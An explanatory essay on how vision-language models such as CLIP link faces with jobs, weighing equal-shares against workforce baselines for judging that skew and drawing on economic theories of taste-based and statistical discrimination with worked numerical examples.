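# Statistical discrimination, taste-based bias, and whether workforce figures can judge the job stereotypes of vision-language models

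## How vision-language models come to link faces with jobs, and why the baseline matters

A vision-language model is an AI system that learns from images and text together. Some of these models match pictures to descriptions, and others answer questions about a picture. The term is sometimes also used for systems that generate pictures from a written request. Researchers have found that such models link some jobs to men and others to women, and that they also link jobs to racial and age groups. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), an audit of healthcare jobs, had four models rank photographs from a demographically balanced collection of faces by how well each fitted the phrase "Photo of a nurse". On average, 95.75% of the faces in each model's top 100 belonged to women.

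Whether that is an error depends on the baseline. A ranking that ignored gender would have returned about 50% women, so by that standard the models overshot by about 46 percentage points. But women make up 87.3% of US nurses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) use in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. Measured against that share, the models overshot by about 8 points.

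The even split is the equal-shares baseline, under which a model is unbiased only if every group appears equally often. For two genders that means half each, and for seven racial groups a seventh each. The 87.3% is a base rate, the actual share of a group in a stated population. An auditor who expects the model's output to match the base rate among people who hold the job is using the workforce baseline. Skew means an uneven split of demographic groups in what a model returns for a job title, whether or not the split is an error.

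### How CLIP matches pictures with words

All four models in the nurse test belong to the CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) family, which OpenAI released in 2021. Two were OpenAI's own, and two were versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart trained on different data. A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector in a shared space, and a picture fits a phrase well when their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

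Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the original CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text, gathered from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries, a list built around every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. This cap evens out the topics but not the people pictured under each one, so if most web pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, most of the pairs collected for that word will too.

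The model learns by matching images with their texts. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the match scores of those pairs and lower the scores of the more than one billion incorrect pairings. No one gives the model a definition of a nurse, and any feature of an image that helps identify its caption reduces the training error. For a picture of a nurse, that feature could be a uniform or a hospital corridor, but it could also be the person's apparent gender.

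The match score is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here *f(x)* is the vector for image *x* and *g(t)* is the vector for text *t*. The top of the fraction is their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the phrase "Photo of a nurse" has the vector (3, 4), face A has (4, 3) and face B has (12, 5), then face A scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and face B scores (36 + 20) / (5 × 13), or about 0.86. Face A ranks higher despite its smaller dot product because, after dividing by the lengths, only the vectors' directions affect the score. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1 beforehand, which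 makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity, as the textbook-style account in *Generative Models* (2026) points out.

Top-k retrieval, the method behind the nurse figure, computes this score for every image in a collection and keeps the *k* images with the highest scores. Because it sets no minimum score, a search for nurses with *k* set to 100 returns 100 faces even if the collection contains no nurses.

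### What the training captions contribute

There is fairly direct evidence that vision-language models learn the link between job and gender from captions. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took examples of the stereotypes they had found in CLIP models and showed that the same stereotypes appear in a large image-text dataset used to train such models. They suggest that uneven representation of groups in the data may be a root cause.

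*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured the relation across a much larger vocabulary. LAION-400M is a public set of 400 million captioned web images used to train several OpenCLIP models. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the images. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, the researchers calculated how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They compared this share with CLIP's gender association for the word, measured as how much closer the model placed it to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight-line fit on the caption shares explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations,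 depending on the test pictures. For two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from a related dataset, the figure was about 64%.

That is a strong relation. Words that lean female in the captions also tend to lean female in the model, but the two leans may differ in size. The relation also leaves at least a third of the variation unexplained, which may come from indirect associations, the training process or something else. The team's results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

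The finding also bears on the choice of baseline. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so it learns from how people photograph and describe the world. This training doesn't use labour statistics, so any resemblance between the model's output and the workforce comes indirectly, through the web.

### Ranking, answering and generating

Researchers measure skew in three kinds of output, and the same job title can give quite different results in each.

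Studies that rank existing photographs of faces usually use FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled it because most public face datasets consisted largely of white faces. It holds 108,501 faces, most of them from a public archive of Flickr photographs and some from Twitter and online newspapers. They ran a face detector over the archive rather than searching by keyword, because a query such as "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces. They labelled a random 7,125 faces to estimate the demographic make-up of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they drew from each country. In the later stages they stopped drawing from the United States and Europe.

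Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of every face. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, they sent the image to three more workers and discarded it if those did not agree either. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces for which its labels differed from the workers'.

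FairFace is an approximately balanced set of faces. The balancing was mainly by race, across seven groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino). The set also labels gender with two values and age in nine bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged the nine bands into five and found the counts uneven by both age and race. All the labels record how a face looks to strangers, which may differ from how the person identifies.

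More important for the nurse result, FairFace does not record what the people in it do for a living. Its entry in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of data for fairness research, lists race, age, gender and a skin-tone label that later researchers added. The dataset also has no descriptions of the faces, so Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, had to compose captions from the age, race and gender labels. When a model returns a given face for "nurse", that choice therefore cannot be judged right or wrong, but the overall split of the faces it returns can be judged.

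Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four chat-style models, which answer questions about pictures. They used 60 computer-generated pictures for each job, showing workers with no visible face or other sign of gender. When asked only to describe what the person was doing, three of the models never assigned a gender to the nurses, and the fourth, LLaVA, did so in fewer than one answer in ten. When required to guess "male" or "female" in one word, the models answered "female" for between 42% and 67% of the nurses. So a model can show almost no skew or a lot of it on the same pictures, depending on how the question is worded.

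A model that generates an image from text has to choose the person's appearance. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 100 images of nurses with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion and used software to classify the nurses' apparent gender. The software classified between 58% and 65% of each version's nurses as women.

Some of these models share components. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes, and LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. Models that share a component can evidently still produce different results. LLaVA gave the lowest share of "female" guesses for nurses of the four chat-style models, while CLIP returned almost only women when ranking faces.

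| What the model does | Women, for "nurse" | Gap from equal shares (50%) | Gap from US workforce (87.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks face photographs | 90–99% | +40 to +49 points | +3 to +12 points |
| Guesses the gender of an obscured figure | 42–67% | −8 to +17 points | −45 to −20 points |
| Generates a new picture | 58–65% | +8 to +15 points | −29 to −22 points |

### What changes with the baseline

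In the ranking test, the share of women is above both baselines, so an auditor using either one would conclude that the models show too many women. The choice of baseline would change only the size of the excess. In the generation test, the share falls between the two baselines, so Stable Diffusion draws too many female nurses compared with equal shares and too few compared with the workforce. With 100 images per model, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the excess over equal shares may be sampling error for some of the four versions. The shortfall against the workforce is too large for sampling error to explain.

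The workforce column is a natural target for a large batch of generated pictures, but much less so for a series of single guesses. Someone who knew that 87.3% of nurses are women, and who wanted to be right about real nurses as often as possible, would guess "female" every time and be right about 87% of the time. Guessing "female" at random for 87.3% of nurses and "male" for the rest would lower that to about 78%.

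*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared the output of commercial image generators with both an even split and the US workforce. For male-dominated jobs, 93.0% of the images showed men, compared with an average of 81.1% in the workforce. For female-dominated jobs, 22.5% showed men, compared with 17.0%. The generators departed from an even split in the direction of the stereotypes, but showed a higher share of men than the workforce in both groups. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The results for male-dominated jobs support this, but the images for female-dominated jobs were on average slightly less lopsided than the US workforce.

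The choice of baseline hardly matters for some jobs. Women are 48% of US scientists in the figures that Gupta and Brown use, but only between 1% and 18% of the scientists in Stable Diffusion's images were women. That is far too few whether the baseline is the actual workforce or an even split. The dispute over baselines is mostly about jobs where the actual workforce is heavily male or heavily female.

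Economists distinguish discrimination based on beliefs about a group from discrimination based on dislike. *Screening and Information-Sharing Externalities* (2020) notes that such beliefs "may well be unfounded". The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) traces formal models of belief-based discrimination to Edmund Phelps and those of dislike to Gary Becker. The distinction matters for interpreting skew in a vision-language model. A model that reproduces a true base rate may not be in error at all, while one that reproduces a false base rate has a mistake that better data could correct. Anything resembling dislike would persist even if the model had the facts right.

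There are three main views on which baseline to use. Siddiqui and colleagues treat a uniform split among the top 100 faces as the sign of an unbiased model and count departures from it as bias. Others hold that the workforce is the proper standard, so a model errs only to the extent that it misrepresents who does the job. Gupta and Brown lean this way when they recommend checking outputs against labour statistics, which reveal gaps that a 50/50 test misses. The third view is that no single baseline suits every use. A search engine finding pictures for a careers leaflet, a program captioning news photographs and a tool sorting job applicants may each need a different standard, and on this view an auditor has to know the task before calling a skew an error.

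## What economists mean by taste-based and statistical discrimination

The distinction between dislike and belief comes from research on hiring and pay. Economists wanted to know why employers in a competitive market would pay two equally productive workers differently. In the 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*, Becker answered that some employers dislike a group enough to give up money to avoid its members. In the early 1970s, Phelps and Kenneth Arrow separately argued that an employer without this dislike might still use a worker's group as a clue to productivity.

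### Dislike as a cost to the employer

In Becker's theory, an employer with a taste for discrimination acts as if hiring someone from the disliked group carried a cost, *d*, on top of the wage. Suppose workers from groups A and B are equally productive, and A workers earn $30 an hour. An employer who dislikes group B and whose *d* is $4 will hire B workers only if their wage is $26 or less. In the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of a prejudice by how much a person will give up to satisfy it, so an employer's taste is judged by what they do rather than what they feel or say.

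The wage gap depends on how many workers group B has relative to the jobs offered by unprejudiced employers, as well as on the average level of prejudice. Suppose employers with no distaste for group B have 1,000 jobs to fill. If group B has 800 workers, all of them can work for these employers at $30 an hour, however prejudiced other employers are. If group B has 1,200 workers, 200 of them must work for employers who dislike them. Group B's wage then has to fall far enough to offset the distaste of the last employer needed to hire them all, and in a competitive market all 1,200 earn that lower wage.

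Competition should erode this gap. When B workers earn $26, an employer with no distaste makes $4 an hour more from each B worker than a rival makes from each A worker. That employer can expand and others can copy it, and their demand for B workers pushes the wage back up towards $30.

Becker expected this pressure to reduce discrimination without ending it. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) gives the example of customers who will pay more to avoid dealing with Black employees, which gives even an unprejudiced employer a reason not to hire them. Competition also does little about unequal state schooling. If a minimum wage or an equal-pay law keeps B wages from falling, prejudiced employers no longer lose money by turning B workers away, and Becker thought this would increase unemployment in group B. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) described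 actual discrimination as the combined effect of employers, workers, consumers, schools and governments.

### Arrow's objection and the later replies

Arrow thought the theory gave competition too small a role. If employers without prejudice make higher profits, they should eventually take over the market, and the wage gap should disappear. In *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1971), Arrow worked through a model in which employers care about both wages and the proportion of white workers in the firm. The model produced segregated firms, which Arrow considered realistic, but no wage gap, which contradicted the evidence.

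Later economists replied that workers cannot move instantly to the best employer. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a 1995 model by Dan Black in which looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, a Black jobseeker who rejects an offer can expect to wait longer for another one. If a quarter of employers refuse, for instance, the jobseeker has to approach a third more employers to get the same number of offers. Black jobseekers therefore have reason to accept lower wages, and unprejudiced employers, knowing this, offer them less. In this model, prejudiced firms do not necessarily go out of business.

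Lang and Lehmann, in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, conclude that such models can account for lower wages and longer spells of unemployment even when strong prejudice is not widespread. They also find that no existing model explains the racial difference in unemployment rates. So the replies answer Arrow's logical objection, but they don't show how much of the actual pay gap comes from taste.

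### Group averages as evidence about a person

Phelps's employer has no dislike to satisfy and wants only to predict how productive an applicant will be. The difficulty is that a test or interview measures productivity imperfectly. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write an applicant's score, *y*, as true productivity, *q*, plus a random error, *u*. If the average for the applicant's group is *a*, and both productivity and error follow a bell curve, the best estimate of productivity is

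$$\hat q=(1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\,y,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

The weight γ is the reliability of the score. It is 1 for a perfect test, 0 for a worthless one, and 0.5 when the errors vary as much as true productivity does. The estimate always lies between the score and the group average, because an unusually high score is likely to include some good luck.

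Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. With γ = 0.5, the employer's estimate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 for the first applicant and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for the second. The employer rates the second applicant 5 points lower for the same score.

Taste-based discrimination can produce the same numbers. If both groups average 60, both applicants have an estimated productivity of 65. An employer with a distaste of *d* = 5 for the second group then treats that group's applicant as if the estimate were 60. Anyone who saw only this decision could not tell whether it came from taste-based or statistical discrimination.

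The two employers behave differently once the test improves:

| Reason for the gap | Reliability (γ) | First applicant | Second applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (group averages 60 and 50) | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Taste (both averages 60, *d* = 5) | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Belief (group averages 60 and 50) | 0.9 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| Taste (both averages 60, *d* = 5) | 0.9 | 69 | 64 | 5 |

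The gap caused by belief is (1 − γ) times the difference between the group averages, so it shrinks as evidence about the individual improves. The gap caused by taste stays at 5 because the employer already knows the applicant's productivity. Several methods for distinguishing belief from taste in data rely on this contrast.

Economists disagree about whether Phelps's employer discriminates. Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity. If the employer has the averages right, each group earns on average what it produces, so by their definition the employer doesn't discriminate between the groups. But equally productive individuals can still be paid differently. Suppose two workers, one from each group, both have a true productivity of 70. With γ = 0.5, their scores will average 70 over many tests, but the employer's estimates will average 65 for one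 and 60 for the other. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing", though they expected it to decline as employers learned more about their workers.

### When a test is less reliable for one group

Groups with the same average can also fare differently if the test is more reliable for one of them. Phelps had mostly assumed that scores predict productivity better for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain thought the opposite more plausible, partly because college entrance scores had predicted grades less reliably for Black students.

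Suppose groups A and B both average 60, and γ is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An A worker who scores 70 gets an estimate of 68, while a B worker with the same score gets 64. At a score of 50, the A worker gets 52 and the B worker gets 56. The employer gives B scores less weight, which hurts high-scoring B workers and helps low-scoring ones. If pay equals estimated productivity, the two groups still earn the same on average.

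Aigner and Cain gave two reasons why average pay might still differ between the groups. One is that employers may dislike uncertainty. True productivity varies more around the estimate for the group with the less reliable test, so a cautious employer will deduct more from that group's pay. If the variance of productivity is 100 in both groups, the variance left after the test is 20 for group A and 60 for group B. An employer who deducts a tenth of that variance pays group A 58 and group B 54 on average. Aigner and Cain doubted that caution could explain all of the actual difference, which they put at perhaps 10% to 30% for workers with the same years of schooling.

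The other reason is that employers often hire only applicants above a cut-off. If an employer requires an estimated productivity of at least 65, A workers need a score of about 66 and B workers need 72.5. If productivity has a variance of 100 in both groups, about 29% of A applicants and 21% of B applicants would get the job, although the two groups are equally productive and the employer requires the same estimated productivity from both.

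Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, proved a general version of the result. In their model, firms assign each worker to whichever task looks most productive and pay accordingly. When two groups have the same skills but one group's observable traits are less informative, no firm pays that group more on average, and some firms pay it less. Firms can therefore hold correct beliefs about each group's average ability and still pay the groups unequally.

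### Beliefs that make themselves true

In Phelps's model the group averages are simply given. Arrow pointed out that they may depend on what employers expect, since workers decide whether to acquire skills partly by asking whether the effort will pay off. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned this idea into a model of promotion. They assumed two groups of workers with the same ability and the same costs of training. Employers cannot see who has trained, but they can see each worker's group and a test result. A negative belief about group B then confirms itself in five steps:

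1. Employers believe that fewer B workers than A workers have trained.
2. They therefore ask for stronger test results before promoting a B worker.
3. Training now does less to improve a B worker's chance of promotion.
4. Fewer B workers decide that training is worth its cost.
5. Employers find that fewer B workers have trained, as they believed.

The loop is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose trained workers pass the test 25% of the time, untrained workers fail it 75% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Promotion is worth 1 unit to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit across the workers in each group. The employer loses twice as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one.

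An employer profits from promoting workers with unclear results only if at least two-thirds of those workers have trained, which happens when at least 40% of the whole group has trained.

If employers are optimistic about group A and promote its unclear cases, trained A workers are certain of promotion and untrained ones have a 25% chance. Training raises the chance by 75 percentage points, so the workers who train are the 75% whose training cost is below 0.75. That is well above 40%, so the optimism is correct. If employers are pessimistic about group B and reject its unclear cases, trained B workers have a 25% chance of promotion and untrained ones have none. Only 25% of B workers train, so the pessimism is correct too.

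Both beliefs are accurate, even though the groups started out identical. It would be wrong to infer from the difference in training that B workers were less capable. Employers would also profit if 75% of B workers trained, but no single employer can bring this about, because workers choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury found that requiring equal promotion rates can end this cycle under some conditions. Under others, employers comply by lowering the standard for B workers so far that training still isn't worthwhile for many of them, and employers continue to hold the same belief about B workers.

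### When the belief is wrong

Phelps's formula gives an estimate whether or not the employer has the group averages right. Suppose groups A and B both really average 60, but the employer believes that B averages 50. Two applicants who score 70 again receive estimates of 65 and 60 when γ = 0.5. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, in which someone treats individuals differently because of mistaken beliefs about their groups. The 2020 review *Race Discrimination* discusses it under the name "invalid statistical discrimination". It makes a third category alongside taste-based and accurate statistical discrimination:

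| Kind of discrimination | Reason for unequal treatment | Better evidence about the individual | Correct information about the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-based | A preference for or against a group | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Accurate statistical | A correct belief about a group | Gap shrinks | Nothing to correct |
| Inaccurate statistical | A mistaken belief about a group | Gap shrinks | The part due to the mistake disappears |

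One decision can combine a true group difference, a mistaken belief and distaste. Suppose group A averages 60 and group B averages 56, but the employer thinks B averages 52 and has a distaste for B worth 1 point. If an applicant from each group scores 70 and γ = 0.5, the employer treats the A applicant as a 65 and the B applicant as a 60. Of the 5-point gap, 2 points come from the true difference between the groups, 2 from the employer's mistake about B's average and 1 from distaste.

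Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' mistakes could explain lasting discrimination. An employer who wrongly thinks white workers are more productive will overpay them and be at a disadvantage against competitors who judge better. They found this explanation even harder to accept than one based on taste, since a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money. But they allowed that the mistake could last if every current and potential employer shared it.

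The market may also fail to correct such beliefs because employers learn mostly about the people they hire. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm chooses between two workers of almost equal promise for a job such as night watch, where only failures get noticed. The firm starts with the slightly more promising worker and keeps that worker until something goes wrong, so it may never find out how good the other one is. The firm's initial beliefs are correct in this model, but a false belief could survive for the same reason. Evaluators may also rely on one another, as in a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg where each evaluator sees reports from earlier evaluators and can misjudge how biased they were.

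### Stereotypes that exaggerate a real difference

A mistaken belief about a group can be based on a real difference. Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2016) proposed that people form stereotypes by giving too much weight to the traits that distinguish one group from another. Their model builds on the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. In the model, a trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group, even if most members of the group lack it.

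In one version of the model, a person starts with the true share of each type in the group and multiplies it by a measure of how representative that type is. If *p* is a type's share in the group and *r* is its share in the comparison group, the believed share is proportional to

$$p\left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{\theta}$$

The person then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion, and the belief is correct when θ = 0.

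Suppose women are 60% of the people in a job and 50% of all workers, and let θ = 1. The weight for women is 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.5) = 0.72, and the weight for men is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.5) = 0.32. The believed share of women is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.32), or about 69%. The person is right that women are more common in this job than elsewhere but overstates their share by about 9 percentage points. If women were 50% of the people in the job, there would be no difference to exaggerate and the belief would be correct.

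The error also depends on the comparison job. If the person compares the same job with one where 75% of workers are women, the believed share of women falls to about 43%. Women are still the majority in the job, but the person now thinks of it as mostly male because it has a larger share of men than the comparison job.

The distortion can be much larger for rare traits. If 10% of one group are engineers, compared with 2% of another, the same formula with θ = 1 gives a believed share of about 38% for the first group. Engineers are typical of that group only in that they are rarer in the other. Bordalo and co-authors describe such stereotypes as having a "kernel of truth". They still count as inaccurate in the three-way classification because they exaggerate the difference, even though they get its direction right.

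### What makes a belief accurate

Aigner and Cain complained that some definitions of statistical discrimination left out an essential question: "Are the group characteristics correctly judged on average?" To answer it, we must specify a population and a trait, and know the correct rate of that trait in that population.

The claim that women are 87.3% of US nurses has all three. It is easy to confuse with a claim about the share of US women who are nurses, which concerns a different population. In a town with 1,000 working women and 1,000 working men, of whom 40 women and 6 men are nurses, 87% of the nurses are women but only 4% of the working women are nurses. Someone there who guessed that a nurse was a woman would usually be right, but would usually be wrong to guess that a working woman was a nurse.

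An employer can also misjudge applicants by using a correct average for the wrong population. Phelps's formula requires the average for the people the employer is judging. If the members of a group who apply for a job are more skilled than the group as a whole, an employer who uses the whole group's average will underestimate them.

An employer can just as easily substitute one trait for another. The trait in Phelps's model is productivity, which a group's share of a job does not measure. An employer who concludes from the 87.3% figure that women make better nurses has inferred who does the job well from who holds it. Coate and Loury's employers, who correctly believe that only a quarter of B workers have trained, would make a similar mistake if they inferred that B workers are less able to learn.

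Finally, an accurate belief must get the rate right. Most US nurses are women, but someone who expects 99% of them to be women overstates the share by nearly 12 percentage points, even though they have the right population, trait and direction.

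## The case for equal shares

An auditor needs a population, a trait and a correct rate to judge whether a belief about nurses is accurate. Supporters of the equal-shares baseline think an audit of face photographs does not need these, because a face is not evidence of a person's job. If a model ranks women's faces above men's for "nurse", it has judged individuals by their group, which supporters consider a fault whether or not most nurses are women.

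Image-search researchers took this position early. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, used CLIP to search a photo collection for "a person is cooking" and found that only 2 of the top 10 pictures showed women. The query does not mention gender, so they expected a fair model to return about as many women as men. They also argued that lopsided results do harm because search engines help shape how people see the world. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) still uses the equal-shares standard, judging a method for reducing bias by how close a model's top 1,000 FairFace matches come to an even split.

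### What a face can show about a job

Suppose a hiring manager sees two cropped photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, and has to say which of them is the nurse. The photographs show no uniform, badge or hospital ward, so the manager can rely only on beliefs about women and men in general. In Phelps's formula, this is a test with a reliability of 0, so the estimate for each person is their group's average. The two estimates can differ only because the people belong to different groups.

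Hamidieh and colleagues reason about CLIP in the same way. Their test pictures contain only a face, so they argue that any link CLIP makes between a picture and a word must come from the model's own bias.

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) built this premise into a test for chat-style models. They showed eight models 1,505 face photographs and asked, among other things, whether the person would more likely be a nurse or a doctor if they worked in healthcare. The models could also answer "Cannot tell", the only answer the researchers counted as sound. On questions about jobs, health and criminality that a face could not settle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a different answer 6.9% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision did so 99% of the time. So it is realistic to ask a model to decline to guess, although some models hardly ever do.

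Top-k retrieval always returns *k* faces, so a model that ranks photographs cannot abstain. The closest it can come is to rank faces without regard to group, which would return roughly equal shares from a collection with equal numbers from each group. This is probably the best argument for the baseline, because equal shares follow from the lack of evidence in a face, without any assumption about who works as a nurse.

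Equal treatment is not enough on its own, however. Llama 3.2 Vision's rate of unsupported answers differed by only 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups, the smallest gap of the eight models, because it guessed about nearly everyone. The gap also doesn't reflect which answers a model gives. A model that called every woman a nurse and every man a doctor would have a gap of zero. That model would fail the equal-shares baseline, but a model that assigned the two jobs by coin toss would meet it, even though it would also be guessing about everyone.

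### A standard without workforce figures

Equal shares are also more practical, because an auditor only has to count faces. To use the workforce baseline, the auditor also has to choose a country, a year and an official job category that matches the prompt, and people can dispute each choice.

An equal-shares baseline makes it easier to compare models and languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Hindi, Xhosa and Finnish, on balanced sets of faces. They tested links with crime and character traits rather than jobs, but an audit of jobs could work the same way. An auditor who used a workforce baseline for Spanish prompts would have to choose one of about twenty Spanish-speaking countries or combine their figures.

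The standard still depends on some choices, including the list of groups. An equal share for White people is a seventh in FairFace, which has seven groups, but a fifth in the second face collection that Al Sahili and colleagues used, which has five. FairFace also counts East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people separately, so equal shares would make about 43% of the faces Asian.

FairFace is also slightly uneven by gender. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that its training set is 47% women and 53% men. A ranking that ignored gender would therefore return about 47 women in every 100 faces. This three-point difference from an equal share hardly matters for nurses, but it could decide whether a job close to parity counts as skewed.

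### The healthcare audit and its predecessor

Siddiqui and colleagues applied the equal-shares standard to 33 healthcare roles: 14 kinds of doctor; 13 nursing, technical and emergency roles; and 6 hospital support jobs such as receptionist and cleaner. Every prompt followed the pattern "Photo of a nurse", with no mention of gender, race, age, clothing or equipment. They recorded the perceived gender, race and age of the people in the top 100 FairFace photographs.

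The models tested were OpenAI's CLIP B/16 and B/32, and OpenCLIP L/14 and H/14. The letter gives the size of the image encoder (base, large or huge). The number is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder divides a picture into.

The method comes from the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy (So-B-IT), a list of 374 words that Hamidieh and colleagues compiled in 2024 to look for stereotypes about occupation, crime, religion and other subjects. They too retrieved the top 100 FairFace matches from four CLIP-based models and treated an even split as unbiased. Gender skew was far larger for occupations than for any other subject. In OpenCLIP, more than half of the faces for "homemaker" were Indian women, while "CEO" returned mainly White men. One of the four models had already been adjusted to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias, which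 an audit of gender alone would have missed.

Siddiqui and colleagues condense each split into one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *p* is the list of shares among the retrieved faces and *b* is the list of equal shares, the score is

$$\mathrm{Bias}(p,b)=\tfrac12\,D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,D(b\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+b)$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

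The list *m* is the midpoint between the observed shares and equal shares. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The score is the average divergence of the two lists from *m*.

A score of 0 means that the retrieved faces match equal shares exactly. The upper limit is log 2, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms, and two distributions reach it only if they have no group in common. No result in this audit could reach that limit, because equal shares include every group. If all 100 faces were women, the gender score would be about 0.216. For race, with seven groups, the highest possible score is about 0.478.

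The table below gives the average gender split across the four models. The audit scored each model separately, so the last column applies the formula to the averages.

| Role | Men | Women | Score (highest possible 0.216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.25% | 95.75% | 0.150 |
| Psychiatrist | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0.075 |
| Cardiologist | 82.25% | 17.75% | 0.060 |
| Surgeon | 67.75% | 32.25% | 0.016 |
| Paediatrician | 59.25% | 40.75% | 0.004 |
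| Dermatologist | 49% | 51% | below 0.001 |

The score rises faster than a job's gap from an even split. Nurses are about 46 percentage points from an even split and surgeons about 18, so the gap for nurses is 2.6 times as large, but their score is about nine times as high. The score also doesn't show which gender is the majority, so a job with 96% men would score the same as one with 96% women.

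The racial results differ from what earlier research on high-status jobs might suggest. Among the faces returned for "surgeon", 32.5% were Indian, 17.5% Latino, 13.5% Southeast Asian, 12.75% White, 11.5% East Asian, 6.75% Black and 5.5% Middle Eastern. With equal shares, each of the seven groups would make up 14.3%. Indian faces appeared more than twice as often as that, Black and Middle Eastern faces less than half as often, and White faces slightly less often.

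This split scores about 0.037, more than double the 0.016 for surgeons' gender. Each score is about 8% of the highest possible for its number of groups, so the difference does not mean that the models are twice as biased by race as by gender.

Siddiqui and colleagues show that the models link nurses with women and surgeons with men, but they do not compare any of these results with workforce data, which is a separate exercise.

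### When models disagree

The average for dermatologists looks almost perfectly fair, yet none of the four models came close to an even split:

| Model | Training data | Men among the top 100 for "dermatologist" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 78% |
| CLIP B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 24% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 81% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | LAION-2B | 13% |

Men cannot be both 13% and 81% of the dermatologists in the same workforce, so at least one of these models must be far from the true rate. An auditor can know this without looking the rate up. Supporters of equal shares can use this to answer the claim that a skewed model merely reflects the world, because models that did so should give roughly the same split for the same job.

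The models are unlikely to differ because each reflects a different country, as a defender might argue given that the make-up of a profession varies from place to place. The two OpenAI models learned from the same collection of images and captions, yet one returned mostly men and the other mostly women. The same happened with the two OpenCLIP models, which learned from LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. A difference between models with the same training data must come from something else, such as the size of the encoder, how finely it divides the picture or chance events in training, but we cannot tell which from the audit.

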